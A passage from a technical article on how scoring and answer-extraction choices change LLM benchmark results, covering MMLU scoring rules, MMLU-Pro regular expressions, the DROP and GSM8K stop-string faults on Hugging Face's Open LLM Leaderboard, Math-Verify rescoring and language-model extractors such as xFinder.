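Counting truncated responses as errors is more reasonable with a limit of 8,000 tokens than with Verma's limit of 256. GSM8K problems needed a few hundred tokens in Verma's runs without thinking mode, so a response that reaches 8,000 has probably gone into a loop that a higher limit would not fix. Cheng and colleagues, who used a limit of 4,096 tokens, checked about 100 wrong responses by hand and found at most two truncated responses for any combination of model and prompt, too few to affect their conclusions.

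Reviewing only the responses marked wrong can raise a score but never lower it. An extractor can also mark a response correct by accident, for example when a truncated solution stops at a number that matches the reference. To catch such cases, the evaluator would also need to read a sample of the responses marked correct for every model in the comparison.

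## MMLU and MMLU-Pro: reading a multiple-choice answer

In June 2023, three programs for scoring MMLU gave the same models scores up to 15 points apart and ranked different models first, even though finding a letter from A to D should be easier than finding a number in a worked solution.

The dispute concerned the Open LLM Leaderboard, Hugging Face's ranking of models with public weights. Users noticed that LLaMA-65B scored much lower on MMLU there than in Meta's paper. Hugging Face found that the two scores came from different code. The leaderboard ran the January 2023 version of EleutherAI's harness, while Meta had adapted the original code from the Berkeley team that created MMLU. Hugging Face then ran eight models through both programs and through HELM (Holistic Evaluation of Language Models), Stanford's evaluation suite.

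### Three ways to score one question

All three programs list the four options with letters, end the prompt with "Answer:" and normally put five solved examples in front of the question. They differ mainly in how they get an answer from the model:

- The original code compares the probabilities of the letters A, B, C and D and picks the highest.
- HELM has the model generate its answer, which must be the correct letter.
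- The January 2023 harness compared the probabilities of whole answers, such as "B. carbon dioxide".

Take the photosynthesis question again, with "Plants" as the model's most probable next token and B as its most probable letter. Suppose the model gives the options these probabilities:

| Option | Letter | Text, given the letter | Whole answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. oxygen | 0.08 | 0.90 | 0.072 |
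| B. carbon dioxide | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.060 |
| C. nitrogen | 0.05 | 0.80 | 0.040 |
| D. helium | 0.03 | 0.80 | 0.024 |

The original code picks B, which is correct. HELM marks the answer wrong because the model outputs "Plants". The harness picks A because the model assigns a much lower probability to "carbon dioxide" after "B." than to "oxygen" after "A.", and this outweighs the higher probability it assigns to the letter B.

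The prompts also differed slightly. The original code and HELM began with a line naming the subject. The harness left that line out and put "Choices:" before the options. Hugging Face's comparison therefore doesn't completely isolate the effect of the scoring rule.

### The scores that reordered the models

| Model | Original code | HELM | Harness, January 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-65B | 63.6 | 63.7 | 48.8 |
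| LLaMA-30B | 58.4 | 58.3 | 45.7 |
| Falcon-40B | 55.8 | 57.1 | 52.7 |
| LLaMA-13B | 47.0 | 47.1 | 37.7 |
| LLaMA-7B | 35.1 | 33.9 | 34.2 |
| RedPajama-INCITE-7B | 26.9 | 27.5 | 34.0 |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 26.2 | 25.6 | 33.3 |
| Falcon-7B | 25.4 | 27.8 | 35.0 |

LLaMA-65B leads Falcon-40B by 7.8 points with the original code and by 6.6 in HELM, but trails it by 3.9 in the harness. Falcon-40B also overtakes the smaller LLaMA-30B there. With about 14,000 questions, the standard error of such a difference is about 0.6 points, so chance does not explain the change in which model ranks first.

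The same thing happens among the small models. LLaMA-7B leads Falcon-7B by 9.7 points with the original code and by 6.1 in HELM, but trails by 0.8 in the harness. LLaMA-7B's lead disappears in the harness, but a gap of 0.8 could be chance, so this result doesn't show that Falcon-7B is better.

HELM and the original code differ by at most 2.4 points on any model. They order only two of the 28 pairs of models differently, and both pairs involve models scoring close to the 25% expected from guessing. With five examples to copy, the models probably answered with a letter nearly every time, so restricting them to letters made little difference. The harness and the original code order five pairs differently, which gives a Kendall's tau of 0.64.

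The harness also narrowed the spread of scores, raising the three weakest models by 7 to 10 points and lowering LLaMA-65B by almost 15. Part of the reason may be that scoring an option's text resembles the cloze formulation, which also favoured weak base models such as Falcon-7B on ARC-Challenge. A model that handles letters well gains nothing from the extra text, and its score can drop when an option's wording is improbable. This doesn't explain why Falcon-40B lost only 3 points while LLaMA-30B lost 13, and Hugging Face offers no explanation either.

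### How the leaderboard settled it

Contributors to the harness, notably a developer called ollmer, rewrote its MMLU test to match the original code. Hugging Face then began rerunning every model on the leaderboard. The change made the leaderboard's scores comparable with Meta's, but it did not show that the original method was the best.

Hugging Face considered choosing whichever method gave the highest average score, to show as much of each model's ability as possible. It thought this would favour the original code, although HELM's average is slightly higher in Hugging Face's table, at 42.6 against 42.3. It also worried that restricting answers to four letters might help weak models too much.

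### Whole-answer scoring does not always change the order

Pimentel, Christophe and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Metrics*, compared letter and whole-answer scoring with the same prompt throughout and no examples. These are their MMLU scores:

| Scoring rule | Llama2-70B | Mistral-7B | Llama2-13B | Llama2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letter only | 66.5 | 61.8 | 53.1 | 42.6 |
| Whole answer | 65.8 | 58.2 | 51.0 | 38.2 |
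| Whole answer, per token | 62.8 | 54.1 | 48.3 | 37.7 |
| Whole answer, per character | 61.4 | 52.5 | 47.1 | 36.5 |

Mistral-7B's score varies by more than 9 points across the four rules, but all four rank the models in the same order. Adjacent models are at least 4.7 points apart under every rule, and switching rules changes their scores by amounts too similar to reverse the order.

On MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, the letter rule did not separate the models. All four scored between 22.9% and 25.1%, roughly what guessing would give. With whole answers, they scored between 28.4% and 50.8%. Pimentel and colleagues do not explain the low letter scores. The letter probabilities probably did not reflect the answers the models would have given, since a model that scores 50.8% by one rule is unlikely to have no medical knowledge.

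### Letter probabilities behind a chat template

Verma produced a clearer case of this failure in 2026, using Qwen3-14B and 1,000 MMLU questions. Two of the four configurations had the model write an answer, and two compared probabilities:

| Prompt | Examples | How the program got the answer | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat template | 0 | Letter extracted from the reply | 77.2% |
| Chat template | 5 | Letter extracted from the reply | 75.2% |
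| Plain text | 5 | Probabilities of the options | 75.8% |
| Chat template | not given | Letter probabilities at the first position | 21.1% |

A chat template is the fixed text and special markers that software puts around a message to show where the user's turn ends and the model's begins. Instruction-tuned models learn to reply inside such a template.

The first three scores are within 2 points of each other, a difference that could be chance with 1,000 questions. The fourth is 54 points below the lowest of the three, although the model and the questions are the same. Verma attributes the drop to a mismatch between the chat template and the scoring rule, which depends on the answer letter coming first in the model's reply. With the chat template, the letter did not reliably come first.

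Suppose the model is about to write "The correct option is B." At the first position, it gives "The" a probability of 0.97, A 0.003, B 0.002, and C and D 0.001 each. The scoring rule compares only the letters and picks A, even though the model would have answered B. The four letters have a combined probability of 0.007, so an evaluator who recorded that total would have had reason to doubt the result.

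The score of 21.1% is slightly lower than random guessing should give. This can happen if a rule picks the same letter almost every time and that letter is correct less often than the others.

Verma repeated the comparison between generated answers and letter probabilities on two other models, using a chat template. The gap was 12.6 points on Llama-3.1-8B and 1.6 on Mistral-7B. The plan for these runs specified 500 questions. If they used that many, the gap on Mistral could be due to chance, but the gap on Llama is too large for that.

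The gap varies by model, so an evaluator can't correct for it by adding a fixed number of points, and it can reverse a ranking. In another of Verma's tests, a Mistral-7B model scored 51.0% on MMLU, about 26 points below Qwen3-14B's generated answers. If both models were scored by letter probabilities instead, and Mistral's score changed by only 1.6 points, Mistral would lead Qwen by nearly 30 points. The size of that lead is a rough estimate from separate runs, but the ranking would almost certainly reverse.

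### Why the gap differs between models

Verma did not isolate the cause. Suggested explanations include where each template places the answer and how the model's tokenizer represents letters. In many models, "B" at the start of a line and "B" after a space are different tokens, so a program can look up the probability of the wrong one. Differences in the models' calibration or post-training could also contribute.

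Another possible explanation for Qwen3-14B's result is the Qwen3 family's thinking mode, which had already distorted one of Verma's other experiments. If it was on, the reply would begin with reasoning instead of a letter. This explanation is a guess, because Verma's account of the MMLU experiment does not mention thinking mode.

A model's first token may not match the answer it writes. *My Answer is C* (2024) reports that the two disagreed in 51.4% of cases for Llama2-7B-Chat on MMLU. The model's accuracy was 41.0% when scored on its written answers and 34.9% when scored on its first token. This gap is much smaller than the rate of disagreement because the two answers can differ and both be wrong, and sometimes only the first-token choice is right. Showing models an example of the required format did not solve the problem, and in five of six models it led to more disagreement than a strict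 instruction did.

*Look at the Text* (2024) compares the two methods on four instruction-tuned models without examples:

| Model | First token | Written answer | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 | 53.2 | 53.6 | 0.4 |
| Llama2-13B-Chat | 40.2 | 47.6 | 7.4 |
| Llama2-7B-Chat | 34.9 | 43.1 | 8.2 |
| Gemma-7B-Instruct | 30.2 | 50.8 | 20.6 |

Gemma ranks last when scored by its first token but second when scored by its written answers. Mistral's score barely changes between the two methods, as in Verma's test, perhaps because Mistral models usually start their replies with the answer letter.

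Evaluators have largely stopped using letter probabilities for such models. In *Lecture 12* of the RLHF Book, Lambert says that log-likelihood scoring is standard for models still in pretraining, while scoring generated answers has been standard for further-trained models since about 2024. Scoring generated answers removes the assumption about the first token, but the evaluator then has to extract the letter from text, as with the numbers in GSM8K.

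### MMLU-Pro's extraction rules

Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) introduced *MMLU-Pro*, a harder successor to MMLU with 12,032 questions. They used GPT-4-Turbo to add wrong options, raising the number per question from four to ten. Experts then removed any added option that was correct, which left 83% of the questions with ten options and an average of 9.47 options per question.

On MMLU-Pro, the model reasons step by step before it answers and is instructed to finish with "the answer is (X)". Most models were given five worked examples, but Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemini 1.5 Flash were given none. Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 69.0% and Claude 3 Opus scored 68.5%, a gap that could be due to chance even if their prompts had been the same.

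The paper describes two regular expressions and a random guess. Nowak, Cadet and Chin (2026), in *ABCD*, quote a third expression that comes before the guess. The full sequence is:

1. `answer is \(?([A-J])\)?` looks for the requested phrase, with or without brackets around the letter.
2. `.*[aA]nswer:\s*([A-J])` looks for "Answer:" followed by a letter.
3. `\b[A-J]\b(?!.*\b[A-J]\b)` takes the last capital from A to J that stands alone. Each `\b` marks the edge of a word, and the part starting with `(?!` rejects a letter if another lone capital follows it.
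4. If nothing matches, the program picks one of the options at random.

Suppose the model has settled on option D, "Hydrogen". The result depends on how it ends its response:

| End of the response | Rule that matches | Extracted letter |
|---|---|---|
| "So the answer is (D)." | 1 | D |
| "The correct option is D." | 3 | D |
| "Option D fits best, but I am not certain." | 3 | I |
| "I would choose D. A larger sample would settle it." | 3 | A |
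| "It must be D, since the energy is 5 J." | 3 | J |
| "The answer is Hydrogen." | 1 | H |

The third rule finds the answer in the second response, which the first two rules miss. In the next three responses, it extracts the pronoun "I", the article "A" and the symbol for joules, "J", because all three are valid answer letters on a ten-option question.

The last error occurs because the first rule doesn't require the word to end after the letter, so it reads the H of "Hydrogen" as option H. Models do sometimes answer with the text of an option instead of its letter. *Finding Answers in Thought Matters* (2025) shows a single model answering some MMLU questions with a boxed answer and others with an option's text, such as "Merton" or "fornix". The first rule would match neither word, because M is outside its range and "fornix" starts with a lowercase letter.

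Benchmarks with fewer options can avoid part of the problem. The extractor in *DiversityMedQA* (2024), a medical test with options A to D, is designed to exclude the letter I. MMLU-Pro's extractor can't exclude it because I labels the ninth option.

If the correct answers are spread evenly over the letters, a stray "I" is right about one time in ten, much like a random guess. But it is harder to detect because the program records that it found an answer. A low failure rate therefore doesn't guarantee that the extracted letters are the model's answers.

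### What the random guess adds

A random guess among ten options is right 10% of the time. If the extraction rules find no answer in 20% of a model's responses, guessing for those responses adds two percentage points (0.20 × 0.10) to the score, compared with counting them as wrong. Some questions have fewer options, which raises the gain to about 2.2 points.

Guessing recovers little of what a model loses through poor formatting. If two models both choose the right option 70% of the time, but the program can read every response from the first and only 80% of those from the second, the first scores 70% and the second 58%. The second model gets 56 points from its readable responses and two from guesses on the rest. If it chose the right option in 70% of the unreadable responses too, perfect extraction would have added 14 points instead of two, so the 12-point gap comes entirely from the format.

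The guess also adds some randomness to the score. With about 2,400 guesses, rescoring the same saved responses would typically move the result by about 0.1 points, which matters only for nearly tied models.

### How often models leave the expected format

Nowak and colleagues counted which extraction rule applied to each response from 13 open models on MMLU-Pro. They had changed the task so that models wrote out the text of the chosen option instead of its letter, and adapted the rules to match:

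- Rule 1 takes the text after "answer is".
- Rule 2 takes the text after "answer:".
- Rule 3 searches the response for the exact text of an option.
- Rule 4 takes the last sentence.

A small language model then compared the extracted text with the options and chose the closest in meaning. The table gives the percentage of responses that each rule handled for eight of the models:

| Model | Rule 1 | Rule 2 | Rule 3 | Rule 4 |
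|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | 72.75 | 1.92 | 8.24 | 17.09 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 83.75 | 2.73 | 3.74 | 9.78 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 91.82 | 3.42 | 1.12 | 3.64 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct | 95.62 | 0.01 | 2.59 | 1.78 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 95.81 | 0.00 | 0.88 | 3.30 |
| Qwen3-8B | 98.56 | 0.00 | 0.67 | 0.76 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 99.62 | 0.01 | 0.12 | 0.25 |
| Nemotron-Cascade-8B | 99.75 | 0.00 | 0.12 | 0.12 |

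For the other five models, rule 1 handled between 96.0% and 99.1% of responses. The two DeepSeek models missed the expected phrase most often. Nowak and colleagues read some of these models' responses and found mainly formatting faults, such as missing spaces. Such faults would cause a rule that looks for "answer is" to fail even if the model had reasoned correctly.

These percentages show that models of similar size can differ greatly in how often they follow the format. They are not failure rates for MMLU-Pro's own rules, since the models were writing words instead of letters. If a program had guessed at random in the 17% of cases where the first DeepSeek model needed rule 4, and the model had been right in 70% of those cases, the DeepSeek model's score would have dropped by about 10 points, while Nemotron-Cascade's would hardly have changed.

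MMLU-Pro's developers are less concerned, writing in the notes to their code, TIGER-AI-Lab's *MMLU-Pro*, that different extraction methods have "minor impact on the results". They give no figures there, and their example command scores a single Llama 3 8B model. The claim is plausible for the models that follow the format in at least 95% of their responses, because the later rules then affect few questions, but it is doubtful for models like the two from DeepSeek. Wang and colleagues also found that scores varied by about 2% across 24 prompt styles, compared with 4–5% on MMLU, but that experiment tested prompt wording, not extraction rules.

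### A language model instead of a guess

Many evaluators now pass a response to a second language model when the regular expressions fail. *Why Do Multilingual Reasoning Gaps Emerge in Reasoning Language Models?* (2025) describes this method for a multilingual version of MMLU-Pro, where a regular expression takes the last match of the closing phrase and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct handles the responses without a match. Taking the last match helps when a model first writes "the answer is B" and then corrects itself. The second model can recover an answer such as "Merton", but it does not receive "The answer is Hydrogen" if the regular expression has already returned H.

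Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, used a similar sequence with GPT-4o-mini as the second step. They extracted an answer from 99.9% of responses. They checked 1,280 items by hand, from the lowest-scoring run for each combination of model, benchmark and access method, and agreed with the program on 98.7%. For most benchmarks, they reviewed only responses that the program had marked wrong or could not read, so they could seldom catch a wrong answer that the program had accepted.

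### Answering without letters

Another reason Nowak and colleagues removed the letters is that models can use them as a shortcut. They built a test called NonsenseQA, in which the questions and four options consist of random words and the "correct" option is also random. No model should score above about 25%, and none scored much higher when the correct options were in random positions. But when the five examples and the test question all had the correct option in the same position, some models picked up the position from the examples and scored above 95%.

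When dashes replaced the letters and answers were written out as text, the average scores of most of the 13 models dropped to near 25%. Nowak and colleagues also measured how much each model's accuracy varied on five real benchmarks as they moved the correct option. Across all five, the dash format cut the variance to about a third of what it was with letters. On MMLU-Pro, however, it lowered the variance for seven models and raised it for six, with almost no change on average.

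## DROP and MATH: two scoring rules that a public leaderboard abandoned

After the dispute over MMLU, Hugging Face corrected the Open LLM Leaderboard's code and kept the benchmark. It added DROP, the reading-comprehension test that also appears in Google's Gemini table, in autumn 2023 but removed it a few weeks later. In February 2025 it replaced the scoring rule for another benchmark, MATH, and rescored every model on the board.

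DROP is a set of questions about Wikipedia paragraphs, and many of the answers require counting, sorting or subtraction. Hugging Face added it to the leaderboard with GSM8K and a sentence-completion test. clefourrier (2023) announced in *NEW! OpenLLMLeaderboard 2023 fall update* that the team had run more than 2,000 models on the three. But most models had an F1 score below 10 out of 100 on DROP, according to *Open LLM Leaderboard*, Hugging Face's post investigating the scores. Hugging Face had expected models with high scores on the older benchmarks to do well on DROP too, but only a few did.

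### How the scorer missed a correct 10

In one case the reference answer was 10, and the model's response began like this:

`10\n\nPassage: The 2011 census recorded a population of 1,001,360`

Each `\n` is a line break. The model gave the right number, left a blank line and started to invent another passage, because the solved examples in its prompt followed that pattern. The scorer then normalised the response and the reference answer in four steps:

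1. It split the text at spaces, hyphens and vertical bars. Line breaks were not on the list, so `10\n\nPassage:` stayed in one piece.
2. It removed punctuation, which left `10\n\nPassage`.
3. It rewrote every piece that was a number in decimal form. The reference "10" became "10.0", and "2011" became "2011.0". The piece `10\n\nPassage` is not a number, so it stayed as it was.
4. It removed articles and turned the remaining line breaks into spaces. Only now did "10" become a separate word, too late for step 3.

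| | After normalisation |
|---|---|
| Reference answer | 10.0 |
| Response | 10 passage 2011.0 census recorded population of 1001360.0 |

The scorer compared the two as sets of words. "10" and "10.0" are different words, so the sets had no words in common and the correct answer scored 0. If the model had written "10" and stopped, step 3 would have turned it into "10.0" and the answer would have scored 1.

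Moving the line-break step to the front would have fixed only part of the problem. One of the response's eight words would then match, giving a precision of 1/8 and a recall of 1. F1 would be 2 × 0.125 × 1 / 1.125, or 0.22, so the model would still have lost most of the credit for a correct answer because of the other seven words.

### The full stop as a stop string

The response included those seven words because the harness ended generation for DROP at the first full stop. The text that ends generation is called a stop string, and base models need one because they often continue after the answer with another question in the style of the prompt.

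Ending the model's output at the first full stop caused two kinds of error. If the answer was 12.25, the harness cut it off at the decimal point, leaving "12". If the model put a line break after its answer instead of a full stop, it went on to invent a passage and stopped only at the first full stop in it.

Hugging Face and the evaluation company Zeno examined the responses of five models, none of which got any decimal answers right. Falcon-180B and Mistral-7B scored much lower than their other results suggested, while Yi-34B and TigerBot-70B did well. Good models that imitated the format of the solved examples lost points for the extra words this added to their answers. Ending the answer with a full stop would have prevented the problem. That may be why Yi-34B and TigerBot-70B did well, but Hugging Face does not say how they ended their answers.

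A user called binhtang had independently found the same fault and reported it under clefourrier's announcement. On the first DROP question, Mistral 7B correctly answered 10, then continued with a passage about the New Orleans Hornets.

### A partial rescoring, then removal

Hugging Face cut each saved response at its first line break and recomputed the scores. This removed the invented passages and avoided the normalisation fault, because "10" now had no text after it. The new DROP scores agreed well with the models' scores on other benchmarks.

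Agreement with other benchmarks is a useful check, but it does not prove that the new scores were right, since a test that always agreed with the others would add nothing. The responses are better evidence, because many contained the reference answer but had scored close to zero.

Rescoring could not fix answers that the harness had cut off at a full stop, because the models had never generated the missing digits. In 10% of cases, the reference answer was a decimal number and the harness had cut off a response that began correctly. Of the other responses, 40% ended in a number that might also have been cut off. Hugging Face estimated that it would have to rerun more than half of the examples. The autumn update had already taken eight years of GPU time, much of it for DROP.

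The leaderboard's harness had followed the official DROP code very closely, so the fix required a new version of the benchmark's scoring. Hugging Face removed DROP pending that version. The six benchmarks that the leaderboard adopted in June 2024 did not include DROP.

### The colon in GSM8K

GSM8K had the same kind of fault, because the harness stopped a model's response at a colon. The forum thread *Question about "until token" of huggingface inference method* gives an example in which a model had to average three typing speeds. The model wrote that it would "add the three speeds and divide by 3:", and the harness stopped it there. The full response ended with the correct answer, 52.

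ArkaAbacus, in *GSM8K Evaluation has a serious bug/oversight*, reran two models without the colon in the list of stop strings:

| Model | With the colon | Without the colon |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 85.8 | 90.9 |
| Smaug-Llama-3-70B | 67.8 | 88.9 |

Llama's lead over Smaug, a model derived from it, shrank from 18 points to 2. Hugging Face replied that it had frozen the harness to give every model the same setup, which helped on some tasks and hurt on others, so the overall ranking should be fair. The two models' results are evidence against this, because the same stop string lowered Llama's score by 5.1 points and Smaug's by 21.1, and Smaug might not regain the difference on other tasks.

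Hugging Face also delayed because it did not have the computing power to rerun more than 6,000 models. When it replaced the leaderboard's benchmarks in 2024, it listed the colon among its reasons in *Performances are plateauing, let's make the leaderboard steep again* and agreed that the colon had "unfairly pushed down the performance of many verbose models".

### MATH-Hard and its required sentence

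One of the new benchmarks was MATH-Hard, the 1,324 hardest competition problems from MATH's seven subjects. *Fixing Open LLM Leaderboard with Math-Verify* (Hugging Face, 2025) describes the test as 5-shot, but Hugging Face's settings page for the leaderboard lists four examples, as does the harness output a user posted in *Cannot replicate leaderboard MATH scores*.

Models had to end their responses with "Final answer is [ANSWER]. I hope it is correct." The wording came from an earlier Google paper on Minerva, a language model for mathematics. The scorer extracted the part in brackets, used the algebra library SymPy to convert it to a mathematical expression, and compared the result with the reference answer.

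In July 2024, the forum user invalid-access pointed out in *What's up with the MATH Lvl 5 score* that Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct had scored only 2.72 on MATH Lvl 5. With Meta's help, Hugging Face traced the problem to a parsing fault, then extracted the answers again from the same saved responses and updated all the scores. In a later thread by MaziyarPanahi, *Llama-3.1 70B Math Hard doesn't match its dataset*, the model's score is 0.31, or 31%.

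This repair did not solve everything. Qwen models still scored far below the results that their developers had published, and Hugging Face found faults at all three stages of scoring. To fix them it built a new scorer, Math-Verify, which goes through the same stages but accepts many more forms of answer. The table gives one fault for each stage:

| Stage | What the scorer received | Old scorer | Math-Verify |
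|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction | "So it's 1/9" | found no answer | 1/9 |
| Symbolic parsing | "The final answer is 2x + 4y + z − 19 = 0. I hope it is correct." | 0 | the whole equation |
| Comparison | 1/3 and 0.333333 | different | equal |

In the first row, the model did not use the required sentence. In the second, it did, but the scorer kept only the right-hand side of the equation. The old scorer also failed to parse "100%", intervals and matrices, and it treated "k = 1" and "1" as different answers.

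In the third row, Math-Verify accepts 0.333333 as a rounded value of 1/3. The two are not exactly equal, so a strict examiner could reject the decimal on a problem that asks for an exact answer.

### Rescoring 3,751 models

Hugging Face rescored all 3,751 models that developers had submitted since June 2024. On average, a model got credit for 61 more problems, which raised its score by 4.66 percentage points. The largest average gains were in algebra (8.27 points) and prealgebra (6.93), where answers are often sets or matrices. A few models gained almost 90 points in these subjects.

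The gains varied widely by model family. Scores more than doubled for Qwen models and nearly tripled for DeepSeek models, which usually put their answers in `\boxed{}`, a format the old scorer could not parse. The top 20 on MATH-Hard changed almost completely. Nvidia's AceMath models took the highest places, followed almost entirely by models derived from Qwen.

The first four places in the overall ranking stayed the same, although many models further down rose by 200 places or more. The overall score averages six benchmarks, so a model that gains 30 points on MATH-Hard gains only 5 overall. That may not be enough to reach the top four, but it can move a model up hundreds of places where many of the table's thousands of models have similar scores.

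Higher scores do not by themselves make Math-Verify a better scorer, since a program that accepted every answer would produce the highest scores. The *Math Verify* documentation lists scores of 0.0802 with the harness's scorer, 0.1288 with Qwen's and 0.1328 with Math-Verify. Qwen's scorer therefore produces most of the same increase over the harness, and the scores don't measure how many wrong answers each scorer accepted. Measuring that requires tests on answers already known to be correct or incorrect.

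Hugging Face now lists the Open LLM Leaderboard among its archived projects. It had evaluated more than 11,000 models.

### Is following the format part of the test?

The old MATH rule had some merits. A correct answer in the wrong form can be useless to a program that reads it. Every model saw the required sentence in several solved examples, so a model that did not copy it had missed a clear pattern. A fixed rule also keeps new scores comparable with old ones, which was Hugging Face's reason for leaving the colon in place.

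On the other side, Yu, Zheng and colleagues (2024) argue in *xFinder* that such benchmarks are meant to measure knowledge and reasoning, so they should not treat a failure to follow instructions as a wrong answer. MATH's required format was also a poor test of instruction following. The model had to say that it hoped its answer was correct, which hardly any application needs. Models trained on mathematics had often learned to put the answer in a box, which is at least as useful as the required sentence, and they lost points for it.

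One of the leaderboard's six benchmarks, IFEval, already tested whether models follow explicit instructions, such as using a certain format or including a keyword. A model that did not follow format instructions could therefore lose points on both IFEval and MATH-Hard, and readers could not tell from the MATH-Hard score how many points it had lost that way.

The scorers also didn't consistently reward models for following the examples. The model that wrote "The final answer is 2x + 4y + z − 19 = 0. I hope it is correct." used the format the examples showed but got no credit. On DROP, some models lost points because they imitated the examples too closely.

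Format compliance is worth measuring, but it should have its own number. Suppose a model answers 1,000 problems. It gives 830 answers in the required form, of which 700 are correct, and 140 in some other readable form, of which 120 are correct. The remaining 30 responses contain no answer. An evaluator could report:

- 70% accuracy under the strict rule
- 82% accuracy when any readable form counts
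- 83% compliance with the required form
- 3% extraction failures

The first figure is useful to someone who will feed the model's answers to a program, and the second to someone who wants to know how good the model is at mathematics. Leaving out the 30 unreadable responses and reporting 820 out of 970, or 84.5%, would be a mistake, because a model that ran out of space on the hardest problems would then look better than one that finished them and got some wrong.

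Some evaluators already publish part of this. Stanford's HELM results list, alongside accuracy, the share of responses that ended at a stop string. On DROP, that figure would have shown how often the full stop cut a response off. *SLMJury*, which studies small language models as judges, reports how often a judge gives a readable verdict separately from how often the verdict is right. The best judges gave readable verdicts more than 99.8% of the time, so their errors came from misjudging answers rather than from formatting.

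In *Where the Verifier Fails*, Xin (2026) recommends the same separation for answer checkers and calls the share of inputs that receive any verdict "coverage". One checker in the study crashed or timed out on 12.7% of correct answers but accepted the rest. Another always returned a verdict but wrongly rejected 4.8% of them. The overall error rates alone would not show that the first checker needs a more robust parser and the second needs better rules.

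### Programs that check for equivalence

Math-Verify is one of several programs that use fixed rules to decide whether two expressions are equal. In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) tested three of these programs on responses to problems from four mathematical datasets. They used GPT-4o to label which responses were correct, and its labels agreed closely with those of human annotators on a sample of 1,000.

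All three programs had precision above 99%, but their average recall was 86%, so they rejected about one correct answer in seven. On the hardest dataset, recall dropped to 78%.

Math-Verify's recall was also lower for stronger models. Huang and colleagues attribute this to complex problems, which only stronger models solve and whose answers are harder to match. A rule-based checker can thus understate the better model's lead or even reverse the ranking. Suppose one model solves 80% of the problems and another 76%. If the checker rejects 10% of the first model's correct answers and 2% of the second's, the first scores 72% and the second 74.5%.

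Xin measured the errors in another way. The study took 4,990 reference answers and rewrote them in ways that could not change their value, for instance by adding a full stop at the end. A checker that rejects such a rewrite has made an error, and no human needs to confirm it. Acceptance varied widely:

| Checker | Equivalent answers accepted |
|---|---|
| String normaliser from DeepSeek-Math | 95.2% |
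| Three-step cascade with SymPy | 87.3% |
| Math-Verify, default settings | 79.9% |
| Math-Verify, plain expressions only | 53.8% |

Spaces, line breaks and punctuation caused 93% of the failures under Math-Verify's default settings. The same characters also caused the DROP scorer to fail, and Xin notes that they are much easier to handle than complicated mathematical notation.

The percentages are not error rates for a real benchmark, because models do not produce the rewrites in the proportions that Xin did. Xin also scored each checker only on the kinds of answer it is supposed to handle, so the four rows cover somewhat different sets of answers. But the two Math-Verify settings gave different results on half of the pairs of answers, so "scored with Math-Verify" is an incomplete description.

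The cascade also accepted wrong answers. It treats two numbers as equal if they differ by no more than 0.01%, so it accepts 10,001 when the reference answer is 10,000. In Xin's tests, it accepted every answer that was off by one when the reference was 10,000 or more, and rejected every one when the reference was lower. The other three checkers rejected all the off-by-one answers.

*Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?* (2026) found that Math-Verify rejected the answer "C" when the reference was "(C)" in text formatting. *Hybrid Reinforcement* (2025) found that Math-Verify also had trouble with answers made up of separate ranges or several pairs of numbers.

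### When a better checker changes the order

*Scorer Choice in Math Reasoning Evaluation* (2026) applied three scoring rules to the same responses from two Qwen3 models. Each model had answered MATH-500, a set of 500 MATH problems, eight times. The prompt asked for a last line beginning with "Answer:", but the models had learned in training to box their answers and often did so without adding that line.

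| Scoring rule | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|
| "Answer:" line, compared as text | 18.55 | 35.05 |
| "Answer:" line or box, compared as text | 78.15 | 71.73 |
| Math-Verify | 96.35 | 94.53 |

The larger model leads by 16.5 points under the first rule and trails by 6.4 under the second. The first gap mostly reflects how often each model wrote the "Answer:" line. Under Math-Verify, the smaller model is 1.8 points ahead, which could be due to chance with 500 problems.

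Extracting the boxed answer added 59.6 points to the 8B model's score, and checking for mathematical equality added another 18.2. The equality check accepted correct answers such as 0.5 for 1/2 or 2√2 for √8, and no list of spelling rules could cover all such cases.

The same post also reports scores for the 8B model after further training to reason more briefly. Under the first rule, its score rose from 18.55 to 84.97. Under Math-Verify, it fell from 96.35 to 93.00. The trained model now often ended with "Answer:" and no box, as the prompt had requested, and Math-Verify could not parse some of these answers, such as the name "Evelyn" or a single letter. A second pass that looked for the "Answer:" line recovered 3.2 points, almost all of the apparent loss. Depending on the rule, a developer could have reported a gain of 66 points or a loss of 3, although the model's ability had barely changed.

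### Language models as extractors

A language model can recognise answers in formats that no hand-written rule covers. Yu and colleagues trained small models, called xFinder, to do this. An xFinder model receives the question, the response and the range of possible answers. It returns the answer given in the response or the label "[No valid answer]", which separates unreadable responses from wrong ones.

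Yu and colleagues compared xFinder with the extraction rules of common evaluation frameworks on 4,482 responses from tasks outside its training data. Human annotators had identified the answer in each response.

| Method | Extracted the right answer | Gave the right verdict |
|---|---|---|
| xFinder, 8 billion parameters | 95.2% | 97.6% |
| xFinder, 0.5 billion parameters | 93.4% | 97.5% |
| OpenCompass | 74.4% | 88.7% |
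| GPT-4 | 69.6% | 84.2% |
| lm-eval harness | 67.8% | 85.9% |

The second column is higher because a wrong response is often still marked wrong when its answer is misread. On mathematical questions, the lm-eval rules extracted only 21% of the answers correctly.

That comparison put the frameworks at a disadvantage, because their rules are written for a particular answer format and the prompts had not asked the models for one. On another set, where some of the prompts asked for a fixed closing sentence, the lm-eval rules extracted 81% of the answers correctly. OpenCompass's figures cover only two of the four question types.

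Yu and colleagues also ranked ten models with each method. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, InternLM2-1.8B-Chat ranked first under the rules of the UltraEval framework and fifth under those of OpenCompass. The two versions of xFinder produced similar rankings, but their agreement is weaker evidence of accuracy than it seems, because both were trained on the same data and could share the same errors.

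The 97.6% also combines two kinds of error, correct answers that xFinder rejected and wrong ones that it accepted. Huang and colleagues measured the second kind for newer models, including xVerify, from several of the researchers who had built xFinder. They gave each model only the responses that Math-Verify had not accepted:

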